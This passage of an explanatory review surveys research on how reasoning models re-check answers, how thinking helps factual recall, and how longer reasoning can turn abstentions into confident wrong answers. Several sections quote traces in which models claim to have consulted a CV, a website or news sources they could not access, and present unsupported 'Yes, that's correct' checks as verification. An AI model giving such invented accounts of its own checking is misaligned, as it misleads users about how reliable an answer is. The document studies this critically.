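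When every re-check the classifier found was suppressed, traces became 11–13% shorter on average and accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model, so some of the checks were useful. On MATH500, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model derived from R1 fell from 90.6% to 87.2%, so it made about a third more errors.

A selective version did better. For each re-check, the program looked up the 30 most similar ones in the collection of 10,000 and suppressed the new one only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. Traces became 8–9% shorter on average, and average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 20.3% with accuracy maintained. In the results table, that figure comes from suppressing every re-check by Qwen3-8B on MATH500, which lowered accuracy slightly, from 95.8% to 95.2%. The selective method's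 largest reduction was 16.8%, on the same problems. Many unnecessary re-checks in mathematics can apparently be identified from past ones because the same manipulations keep coming up, but recall questions have less of that repetition.

Kang and colleagues cut more text, ending Qwen3-8B's trace at the first answer. This saved 30% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH500, the error rate roughly doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%, which suggests that the later text removes a good share of the errors there. The experiment may overstate the benefit of the later text, because a program that mistakes an intermediate value for an answer will stop the model too soon. In another version, the model continued to a third answer on questions where a classifier predicted that reflection would help. This reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens.

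The same researchers asked why models trained on traces full of confirmatory reflections do so well. They took traces that reached the right answer at least seven times and cut them after the first answer, the second and so on up to the sixth. They trained two small models on each version, using the same number of training tokens each time. Models trained on the longest versions scored about 4.1 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of the gain, 3.75 points, came from getting the first answer right more often, and 0.3 points came from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections expose the model to several routes to the same solution.

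Training the models on examples of successful correction did not teach them to correct themselves. The researchers varied the share of training traces that contained a corrective reflection from 0% to 100%, and at every share a wrong answer had only about a 4–6% chance of being followed by a right one. That is a direct estimate of these models' catch rate, and it is close to Model B's, but the models were small and solved fewer than half of the problems.

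### When the model changes course

Some traces switch to a different strategy rather than only re-checking a result. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to look for such shifts in more than a million traces, mostly from small Qwen and Llama models, and found them in 6.3%. For the smallest model, 2.6% of traces with a shift were right, compared with 16.4% of traces without one.

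That gap greatly overstates any harm from the shifts, because about five in six of the smallest model's shifts came from sliding-block puzzles, which it almost never solved with or without a shift. In mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the difference shrank to about 8 points, and on cryptic crosswords they found no reliable difference. Even the remaining 8 points don't show that shifts cause errors, since a model may change strategy because its attempt is already going badly. The results do undercut the idea that an "aha moment", a sudden change of strategy in a trace, is a reason to trust the answer more.

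The researchers also forced the issue. They let the smallest model answer, then asked it again with a sentence telling it to reconsider. Their counts give both rates:

| | Mathematics | Cryptic crosswords |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first pass | 32.2% | 9.7% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 23% | 7% |
| Right answers spoiled | 23% | 62% |
| Right on the second pass | 40.6% | 10.2% |

In mathematics, accuracy rose by more than 8 points after reconsideration, even though the model changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Accuracy rose only because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At these rates, a model that started at 90% would drop to about 72%. A stronger model would probably have better rates, but an improvement after reconsideration doesn't by itself show that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.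 Most of the traces also came from settings that sample words at random, so some of the changes would have happened on any second attempt.

Chen and colleagues got better results by changing how the models reflected. They took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut each trace just after that answer. They then gave the model instructions and examples that asked it, for example, to work out why an attempt failed or consider what would follow from a different choice. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers (69%). This suggests that many checks fail because they repeat the original reasoning, rather than because the problem is too hard for the model.

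Ordinary checks might not reach this 69% catch rate, because the researchers chose only wrong answers, and asking a model to explain a failure may give away that there was one. They didn't report how the same prompt affects right answers. If it made a quarter of them wrong, it would be useless to someone who doesn't already know which answers are wrong.

The checks models make on their own may also be improving. Chen and colleagues found that a newer model, MiniMax-M2, reviewed its own reasoning more often in correct traces than in incorrect ones, a pattern they had not seen in the earlier models.

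### Checks on recalled facts

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics. Chen and colleagues also collected traces on commonsense questions, but left them out of the comparison of right and wrong answers because R1 got nearly all the questions right.

The clearest count for recall comes from Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, 7,227 trivia questions, without a reasoning trace. They then showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct and had it answer again. Gemma was right 75.5% of the time at first. It confirmed 98% of its correct answers and also 68% of its wrong ones. It therefore flagged about 32% of its errors and wrongly flagged about 2% of its correct answers. For every 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

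| | Gemma confirms the answer | Gemma flags the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (755) | 740 | 15 |
| Wrong answers (245) | 167 | 78 |

About 91% of the checks confirm the answer, much as in the mathematics studies, but two thirds of the wrong answers are among those confirmed. A confirmation raises the chance that the answer is right only from 75.5% to about 82%. A flag is much more informative, since about 84% of flagged answers are wrong. A reader should therefore take an objection to a recalled fact seriously and give an approval little weight.

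Spotting an error is easier than fixing it. When Gemma changed an answer, the new one was right only about 28–40% of the time. The whole procedure raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

The check worked even though Gemma had no other way to arrive at the fact. Random variation can't explain the gain either, since Gemma always chose its most probable next word. Kumaran and colleagues compare the check to recognition, as when a person can't recall a name but knows that a suggested one is wrong. Gemma was better at judging answers it had not produced, and less likely to approve them. A model has trouble spotting its own mistakes partly because they are the answers it rated most plausible.

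Gemma was responding to a direct question about its answer, so its catch rate may differ from that of an unprompted "let me double-check" in a trace. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing unprompted checks in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*. They asked questions about the technical specifications of internet protocols and followed individual claims through the traces. In traces that ended in a wrong answer to a sound question, the model made an average of 6.7 false claims of its own. It corrected 42% of them, rejected 13% and kept 46%. When the question itself contained false statements, the model corrected 34% of its own false claims and kept 56%.

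These figures cover only traces that Lu and colleagues selected for their wrong answers, so they leave out any trace in which a correction led to the right answer. In the comparison group, where traces ended in a correct answer, the model corrected only 16% of its false claims, but it made fewer than one per trace. The successful traces had fewer errors to catch, which fits the finding of Kang and colleagues that accuracy depends mostly on the first attempt.

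## What thinking adds when the answer must come from memory

Thinking raises a model's accuracy even on questions with no steps to work out, such as naming the tenth king of Nepal. If re-checks correct few recalled answers, the reason for this gain is less clear. Part of it doesn't depend on what the words in the trace mean.

### The same model with thinking off and on

To isolate the effect of thinking, Gekhman and colleagues used hybrid models, in which a setting turns the trace on or off while the parameters stay the same. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one would confound that effect with any differences in the facts they had stored. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified and on 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, which are built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". They sampled 100 answers per question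 in each mode.

From these samples they calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices with no correct answer. A model that answers a question correctly in 3 of 100 attempts has a pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, of 3% and a pass@10 of about 27%. At large k, pass@k shows whether the model can produce the answer at all.

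Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as k grew. Some answers that turned up with thinking almost never appeared without it. Repeated direct attempts should have caught up if thinking had only made fairly likely answers more likely. Breaking questions into parts probably wasn't the main benefit, because the gains were no larger on questions that SimpleQA Verified labels as needing reasoning or several steps, though few questions have those labels.

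Turning thinking off may not remove all of a model's reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models with thinking turned off still wrote some visible reasoning before their answers, and did so more often on open-ended questions than on yes/no questions. Where that happens, comparing results with thinking on and off understates what thinking contributes.

### Computation without content

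A language model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. A trace of 500 tokens therefore gives it 500 more rounds of computation before it answers, and later rounds can use the internal results of earlier ones. This extra computation could help even if the tokens were meaningless.

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again.

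| Accuracy of a single answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Thinking on | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out 25 of the SimpleQA Verified questions and 39 of the others, so the comparison is approximate. Filler provided roughly three quarters of the gain from thinking on SimpleQA Verified and a larger share on EntityQuestions. The researchers attribute most of the benefit to the facts in real traces, but they measure it mainly by pass@k over many samples. For a single answer, which is what a user normally gets, filler did nearly as well as a real trace.

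Gemini might perform better in thinking mode simply because its training favored that mode. To check, the researchers also tried a trace containing "Let me think." only once. Gemini did worse with it than with the repeated version, so the extra length must have helped. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew until the input reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined steadily up to about 16,000.

One of their example questions is when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, Gemini answered 2019. With thinking, it restated the question, planned a web search that it couldn't carry out, and gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but it answered incorrectly with the single sentence. One question can't rule out luck, but it shows how a reader could see a correct answer after a trace with no visible reason for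 it.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the internals of two large open models as they processed filler, such as dots, letters or counting numbers. One task asked for the age at which Mozart died plus 93. Adding 100 or more of these filler items between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions from 54% to about 72%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model can't work on a question it hasn't read.

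The researchers could also read intermediate results from the models' internal states at the filler tokens. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, the first fact appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. They also copied the internal states at 100 filler dots from one question into another. In 13% of cases on the single-fact task, the model then gave the first question's answer, so the dots carried information that the model used.

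This is good evidence that a model can compute while producing meaningless tokens. It is weaker evidence about recall, because the tasks also required arithmetic or another step. When DeepSeek V3 got a two-fact sum wrong, both facts were usually still readable but the sum was not, so the model had trouble combining the facts rather than finding them. The experiment with "Let me think." is a more direct test for questions that only require recall.

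### Recalling related facts

Real traces on factual questions rarely contain derivations. They list candidates, describe searches and mention facts about the subject. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that mentioning these facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, much as hearing "doctor" makes a person quicker to recognize "nurse". They call the effect factual priming.

This is hard to test because a trace often contains the answer too. The researchers had a language model extract the facts from each trace, then remove anything already in the question and any statement that gave either the correct answer or the model's own answer as the solution. They gave the remaining list to Gemini with thinking off. For comparison, they gave it a meaningless sentence repeated to the same length, to control for the extra computation.

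The real facts helped much more than the filler. When the researchers instead replaced the trace with the list, with thinking on, Gemini matched its full performance on EntityQuestions using far fewer tokens. The list could still mention the correct answer in passing, so they also deleted every fact that contained the answer. This reduced the benefit, but the remaining facts still helped more than the filler.

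When asked to name Nepal's tenth king, Gemini incorrectly answered Jitari Malla with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement about the tenth king from that list and gave Gemini the rest with thinking off. It again answered Birendra, but when they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named an earlier king. Reciting the first nine names seems to have made the tenth easier to produce, even though they don't logically imply it.

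Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, tested whether such facts can help a different model. They trained one model to write linking facts and gave these to a second model whose parameters they kept fixed. On three sets of questions that require combining facts, the fixed Qwen2.5-7B model's average accuracy rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. On three sets of simpler questions, the gains were only about 1 to 2 points. Both models also received some retrieved information, so the test did not measure recall alone, but the fixed model could improve only through what the first model wrote.

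### When the related facts are false

Related facts come from the same memory as the answer, so they can also be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check every fact in Gemini's traces, then compared traces whose facts were all correct with those that had at least one false fact.

| Share of traces that ended in a correct answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
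| All intermediate facts correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Some of this gap comes from question difficulty, since an obscure subject makes both false facts and wrong answers more likely. When the researchers compared traces for the same question, the gap shrank but persisted. They plotted each question's success rate in traces with a false fact against its rate in traces without one. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean no difference. Chance variation in the success rates can also pull the slope below 1, so the real effect may be smaller than it looks.

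A false intermediate fact is therefore a warning sign, but correct facts are only weak evidence that the answer is right. On SimpleQA Verified, most traces whose facts were all correct still did not end in a correct answer. The researchers estimated that using only traces with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. A system that could search the web to verify those facts could usually look up the answer instead.

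### Stored facts and missing facts

Neither mechanism can supply a fact the model never stored, though the model may still make a good guess from related knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test how much the benefit of thinking depends on storage. The researchers showed a model the article's text up to the point where a fact appeared, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if most of the gradable responses to either task were correct.

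A fact counted as known only if it passed a harder test, in which the model had to answer four questions about it, two in each direction, without the article's text. If the fact is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a question in one direction is where Oasis played their first gig, and a question in the other is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

Leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. Thinking reduced those failures to 11–12%. It recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly, and far fewer of those they hadn't stored. This measure of storage is imperfect because the article's text may also help a model guess, but the difference in recovery between stored and unstored facts is large.

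Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points when the facts came from the least visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points when they came from the most visited. GPT-5 gained 19 points when the question reversed the order in which the article presented the fact, and 12 points when it kept the order.

A model can raise its pass@k score by guessing more widely, without becoming more reliable. The researchers in the same study therefore also checked how often models were right on nearly all of eight attempts. Models trained to think improved on this measure too, which wider guessing can't explain. When Gemma 3, which lacks that training, was prompted to reason step by step, it became more likely to answer correctly at least once but less likely to do so consistently. Writing out long reasoning may therefore not be enough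 by itself, and training may teach models how to use it for recall.

Tests on more obscure facts show smaller benefits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 pairs of models with thinking off and on, using 1,311 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Thinking raised accuracy in 18 pairs. Across all 30, the average change was a gain of 2.3 points, and individual changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points to a gain of 17.3. Thinking helped most on moderately hard facts and not at all on the most obscure, which would make sense if easy facts need no help and the most obscure ones are often missing from the model's memory. The paper attributes most of the losses to models declining to answer more often when thinking, so lower accuracy didn't always mean more false answers. *ListQA* (2026) found a similar limit on questions that ask for a list of facts, with thinking improving simple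 lists more than complex ones.

A small average gain can also hide many changes in both directions. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models' answers to the same trivia questions with thinking off and on. The 8-billion-parameter model was right 52.2% of the time without thinking and 56.4% with it. Thinking turned wrong answers into right ones on 11.7% of the questions and right answers into wrong ones on 7.5%. It therefore fixed about 25% of the errors and spoiled about 14% of the correct answers. If the answers involved random sampling, some would have changed between any two runs, so thinking may not have caused every change.

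Wang and colleagues read traces in which thinking had changed a correct answer to a wrong one and often found phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". They argue that when a model is unsure of a fact, longer thinking "does not create new evidence" and can introduce false associations. But they don't report how often the same phrases appeared in traces that fixed a wrong answer, so we can't conclude from this observation that hesitation was harmful.

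### Training models to recall better

Models learn to reason mostly on mathematics and code, so they may not have learned how best to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt found a small sign of this in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy on two sets of factual questions by an average of 0.8 points across four reasoning models. In mathematics, it slightly lowered accuracy for three of the four.

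They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, by reinforcement learning on trivia questions, rewarding only the answer and its format. Its accuracy on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. On SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The traces didn't become visibly better. Their average length on trivia questions grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and in many cases where only the trained model was right, it produced the correct answer earlier. Ma and Hewitt suggest this could still be an improvement, if the model has learned when it doesn't need to reason at length.

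The gain may not depend on the reasoning trace. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer factual questions without any reasoning text. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 63.5% to 69.9% on trivia and from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions. Training mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce occasionally. After training, one or two attempts often did as well as 16 or 32 had before, but with 256 attempts the original model could usually reach the same answers. Like Ma and Hewitt, the researchers found no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA.

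Training on factual questions with reasoning text can also teach a model its own mistakes. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* that 25–55% of the sentences in their models' traces contained a false fact, depending on the model and the questions. Because the training graded only the answer, it also reinforced any false statements in traces that ended in a correct one.

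The researchers turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question and tested the model before and after the training step that rewarded the statement. The models chose the false statement 4.83 percentage points more often afterward, compared with an increase of only 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. They learned false facts about equally well whether or not the trace went on to retract them. In mathematics, a model can reject a wrong step with only a loss of time, but in recall training, a correction in the trace may help with the current question and still strengthen the error for later ones. Choosing a false statement in a test doesn't mean that the model would state it unprompted, but the statement's probability as free text rose as well.

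### A useful check can still be uninformative

In the "Let me think." experiment, the filler made right answers more common, but its words couldn't show which answers were right because they were the same for every question except in length. A re-check that only repeats an answer and approves it could help in the same way, by giving the model more computation before it gives its final answer. The words "that's correct" would then be no better a sign of accuracy than "Let me think." Gekhman and colleagues replaced whole traces, so they did not test whether adding an empty check to an already long trace helps. Their results for very long filler suggest that it could hurt.

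One of Ma and Hewitt's examples shows why the content of a check matters more than its tone. The question asks which writer's early works appeared in *Plain Tales from the Hills*. Before the extra training, GPT-OSS-20B suggested Rabindranath Tagore, then switched to "Abdul Hamid". It wrote "Let's check", repeated that name beside the title and a date, added "Yes" and gave it as the answer. The correct answer is Rudyard Kipling. The check sounds decisive but gives no independent reason to believe the name.

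The other question is in which country the Manuel M. Torres Dam is the largest hydroelectric plant. The trained model's trace looks much worse here, because it moves between Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia and uses "wait" and "I think" several times. It then gives a fuller name, Manuel Moreno Torres, places the dam on the Grijalva River in Chiapas, and correctly answers Mexico. The name, river and state are new claims that fit together and that a reader can look up, whereas the "Yes" in the first trace adds nothing to check. These details could also have been false, and two examples can't show how often either pattern leads to a right answer.

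## How a guess becomes a confident restatement

Turning reasoning on often helps a model recall a fact, but making it reason for longer adds little. Often the main effect of longer reasoning is that the model answers where it would otherwise have written "I don't know", and most of these extra answers are wrong. In the trace, the model keeps restating a tentative guess in more certain words.

### Longer thinking and wrong answers

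In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models at several lengths of reasoning, without search or other tools. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which covers things people commonly want to know, and all 824 from FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. One FRAMES question asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

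To lengthen the reasoning, the researchers raised the effort setting on OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini, and the thinking-token budget on Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For Qwen3 and the smaller models derived from R1, they used budget forcing, with up to 12 rounds of "Wait". They told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of the questions under that instruction, so the researchers dropped it for those two.

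For most models, more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort and got about the same share of questions right. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but nothing more at 2,048. With the smallest budget, they often ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning.

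The share of all questions that a model answered wrongly changed much more:

| Model | Change in wrong answers on SimpleQA with longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | over +15 points |
| o3-mini | +12 points |
| GPT-5 | +9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | over −12 points |

### A change in willingness to answer

To find out why longer reasoning changed the number of wrong answers, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same questions at two lengths of reasoning, focusing on questions where only one of the two responses was a wrong answer. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new wrong answers at high effort were to questions the model had declined to answer at low effort. When models gave fewer wrong answers with longer reasoning, they mostly abstained on the questions they had stopped getting wrong,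 rather than answering them correctly. Grok-3 mini abstained on 93.1% of such questions at high effort.

The 95.0% figure is limited evidence because Ma and Hewitt measured gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on SimpleQA at only 3.5%, so nearly all of its responses that weren't wrong at low effort were probably abstentions. The totals are better evidence. Wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points with little change in accuracy, so the model must have switched from abstaining to answering on about a quarter of the questions.

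An invented example with 100 questions shows why accuracy alone can hide this:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 25 | 27 |
| Wrong | 15 | 43 |
| Declined | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 37.5% | 61% |

Accuracy rises from 25% to 27%, but the model attempts 30 more questions and gets only two more right. Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. Under that rule, the model scores 25 − 15p at low effort and 27 − 43p at high effort. High effort scores higher only if p is below 1/14, meaning that a wrong answer does less than a fourteenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

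Switching reasoning on can also lead a model to answer wrongly where it would otherwise have declined. Ko and colleagues gave HCX SEED-14B, a Korean model, English translations of their questions about Korean culture. With reasoning on, the share of questions it declined fell from 44.9% to 0.6%, but its accuracy rose only from 8.5% to 15.3%, so the share it answered wrongly rose from about 47% to 84%.

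Other models move in the opposite direction. When Zhao and colleagues switched reasoning on for Qwen3-8B, its wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 77.1% to 30.0%, but its accuracy stayed below 4%. Errors fell because the model declined more questions, not because it recalled more facts. A change in error rate is therefore weak evidence about a model's recall unless the abstention rate is reported too.

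### From "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure"

Zhao and colleagues print traces in which a guess hardens into an answer. One question asks when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence. The correct answer is 1993. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b tries 2011, 2012 and 2014, writes that it is uncertain, and declines. At high effort, it goes through these stages:

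| Wording | Support the model offers |
|---|---|
| "awarded AAAI Fellow in 2008?" | None, and it soon tries 2004 as well |
| "maybe in 2005" | His influence on the field |
| "That might be correct" | A sentence it claims to remember, which gives the year as 2005 |
| "Yes I think that is correct" | His CV, which "maybe lists" the award under 2005 |
| "So I think it's safe" | The list of fellows on the AAAI website, which it claims to have read |
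| "I'm fairly sure it's 2005" | An entry on that list with his university, alongside another fellow's name |

The model could not open a CV or a website. It first presented a CV entry as a guess, then a few lines later used the same imagined entry to check the year. It expressed doubt several times, as in "I'm not entirely sure", but responded by producing another detail that agreed with 2005. Early on, it also stated that the society named its first fellows in 2001. This was false, since Mylopoulos became a fellow in 1993, but the model then considered only years from 2001 onward.

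The researchers compare this pattern to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe. A simpler possible description is that each invented detail becomes part of the input for the next one, so once 2005 appears several times in the text, the model is more likely to write it again.

The instruction may also have contributed. It allowed the model to answer only if it was sure, and that condition comes up repeatedly in the trace. To answer without breaking the rule, the model first had to write that it was sure. But the instruction can't fully explain the greater willingness to answer, because GPT-5 mini received no such instruction and also gave more wrong answers at high effort.

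A provider's summary of the reasoning can show the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for the amount of Jeffrey Epstein's bond at a Florida jail in July 2006. With 256 thinking tokens, the summary ends with a plan to look for the figure, and the model declines to answer. With 512, the summary describes a "mental simulation" of a search, then confirmation from CNN and The New York Times that the bond was $2 million, when it was actually $3,000. Declining was the better response, but the model seems to have declined because it ran out of tokens, not because of doubt.

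A model can even generate a clue to the right answer in its trace and then discard it. One FRAMES question asks for the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. gpt-oss-20b assumes that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024, picks a game from 2014 and names "The Ark" as its villain. After confirming this many times, it mentions that *Borderlands 2* came out in 2012, ten years before the actual release of *Wonderlands* in 2022. It then writes that 2022 "is not 10 years prior" and returns to The Ark. The correct answer is Handsome Jack, the villain of *Borderlands 2*.

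These examples were chosen, so they can't show how common the pattern is. For broader evidence, the researchers measured where the final wrong answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's traces. On SimpleQA, it first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. The wrong answer also came up more often after its first appearance.

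The wrong answers that Zhao and colleagues describe as appearing earlier at high effort do so only relative to the length of the trace. If a low-effort trace has 300 tokens and a high-effort trace has 2,400, the wrong answer would first appear later at high effort, around token 413 instead of token 137. The text after the guess would grow from about 160 tokens to nearly 2,000. Little of the extra text would go into finding a candidate, and most of it would come after the model has written down the answer it will give.

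The researchers also had five models answer each question in up to 15 separate attempts and took the most common response. Accuracy again improved little for most of them, but wrong answers became rarer for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the improvement came from abstentions. This is probably because each attempt starts without the earlier guess in its input, so the wrong years vary between attempts while "I don't know" stays the same. Within a single trace, the tenth mention of 2005 depends on the previous nine, so it isn't independent evidence for that year.

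### A limit on what thinking can add

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for the lack of progress in accuracy. It rests on two assumptions:

- The answer is an arbitrary fact. It is equally likely to be any of m candidates, and facts about other questions carry no information about it.
- The model stays fixed while it works on the question and uses no outside source.

Let c be the question, A the correct answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes and R its final response. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The model produces T from the question and its own parameters, and R comes from T. The correct answer can therefore influence the response only through what training left in the model:

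I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which holds that processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns the limit on information into a limit on accuracy:

P(R ≠ A | c) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | c) + log 2) / log m

A birthday has m = 365 possible values, so log m is about 8.5 bits, and log 2 is 1 bit. If the model has no information about the birthday, its accuracy can be at most 1/8.5, or about 12%, however long its reasoning is. If it has 3 bits, enough to narrow the candidates to about an eighth, the limit is 4/8.5, or 47%. The bound is loose, since a model with no information would be right only about 0.3% of the time.

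This formula counts an abstention as an error, so the bound also implies a minimum rate of wrong answers. A model that has no information about a set of birthdays but answers 60% of the questions must get at least 48% of all the questions wrong. The theory doesn't explain why a model would attempt more questions after thinking longer. Zhao and colleagues treat that increase as a separate, experimental finding.

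Switching reasoning on can still improve accuracy, because the bound limits what a fixed model contains, and accuracy also depends on how much of that the model retrieves. GPT-5 answered 20.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly with minimal reasoning and 41.4% at low effort. Its parameters were the same both times, so the information behind the extra correct answers must already have been in them. Raising the effort further barely changed its F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones.

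The first assumption is also too strict, because facts often carry information about one another, as with the list of Nepal's kings that helped Gemini name the tenth. Zhao and colleagues show that the limit on information still holds when some answers are more likely than others, but guessing then works better. The bound also can't show that a particular model has reached its limit, because nobody can directly measure how much information the model holds about a given fact. Even with thinking on, the leading models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* failed to recall some of their stored facts. A model with a flat accuracy curve may therefore still hold facts that more thinking of the same kind doesn't recall.

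If the bound explains the flat curve, more reasoning should improve accuracy once the model has an outside source. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini on 200 hard research questions, with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. Longer reasoning is therefore a good sign when the model is reading new evidence but a poor one when it has only its memory.

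### Checks that fail to remove a false claim

Lu and colleagues, who followed individual claims through traces about internet protocols, argue that reflection itself reinforces errors. On sound questions, traces that ended in a wrong answer averaged 37.1 hedging words, such as "perhaps" and "maybe", and 9.3 explicit reflections. Traces that ended in a right answer averaged 16.9 and 4.4. The wrong traces were also longer, so they had 2.2 times as many hedges in total but about 1.6 times as many per 1,000 tokens.

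These counts don't show that reflection caused the errors, because gaps in the model's knowledge could produce both more reflection and more wrong answers. Lu and colleagues also propose a formula in which confidence in a claim rises when the claim resembles the user's prompt, but they assumed this relationship rather than measuring it. Their best support comes from reading traces, where they found that the model's confidence rose after a self-directed question or an "if" clause that added no evidence.

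The model could notice a false statement in a question and still build its answer around it. Of 863 questions with false statements built in, it gave an acceptable answer that rejected the errors for only 92. Yet in the traces that ended in a wrong answer, it had corrected or rejected about 74% of the planted errors. It also made about five false claims of its own per trace, and some of these supported the premise it had just questioned.

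The researchers also edited traces and let the model continue from there. In traces that had led to a wrong answer, the model accepted about 72% of the edits but reversed the error in only 22.5% of cases. Edits near the start changed the later reasoning more than edits near the end. That fits the Mylopoulos trace, where a late correction would come after many repetitions of 2005 and have to outweigh them.

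Training may affect how strongly a model persists in an early mistake. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) compares reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. All four models trained on example traces and then with reinforcement learning were more accurate than their counterparts. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Models with only one of the two kinds of training mostly did worse than their counterparts. The largest drop was for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning and fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

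Yao and colleagues then looked for two faults in the traces behind wrong answers. In flaw repetition, the model keeps returning to the same mistaken idea in different words. In a think-answer mismatch, the final answer doesn't match the trace.

| Training | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA / TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA / TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Example traces, then reinforcement learning | 5.6% / 5.8% | 1.0% / 1.0% |
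| Reinforcement learning only | 17.8% / 14.7% | 4.6% / 4.3% |
| Example traces only | 9.7% / 17.9% | 1.0% / 1.7% |

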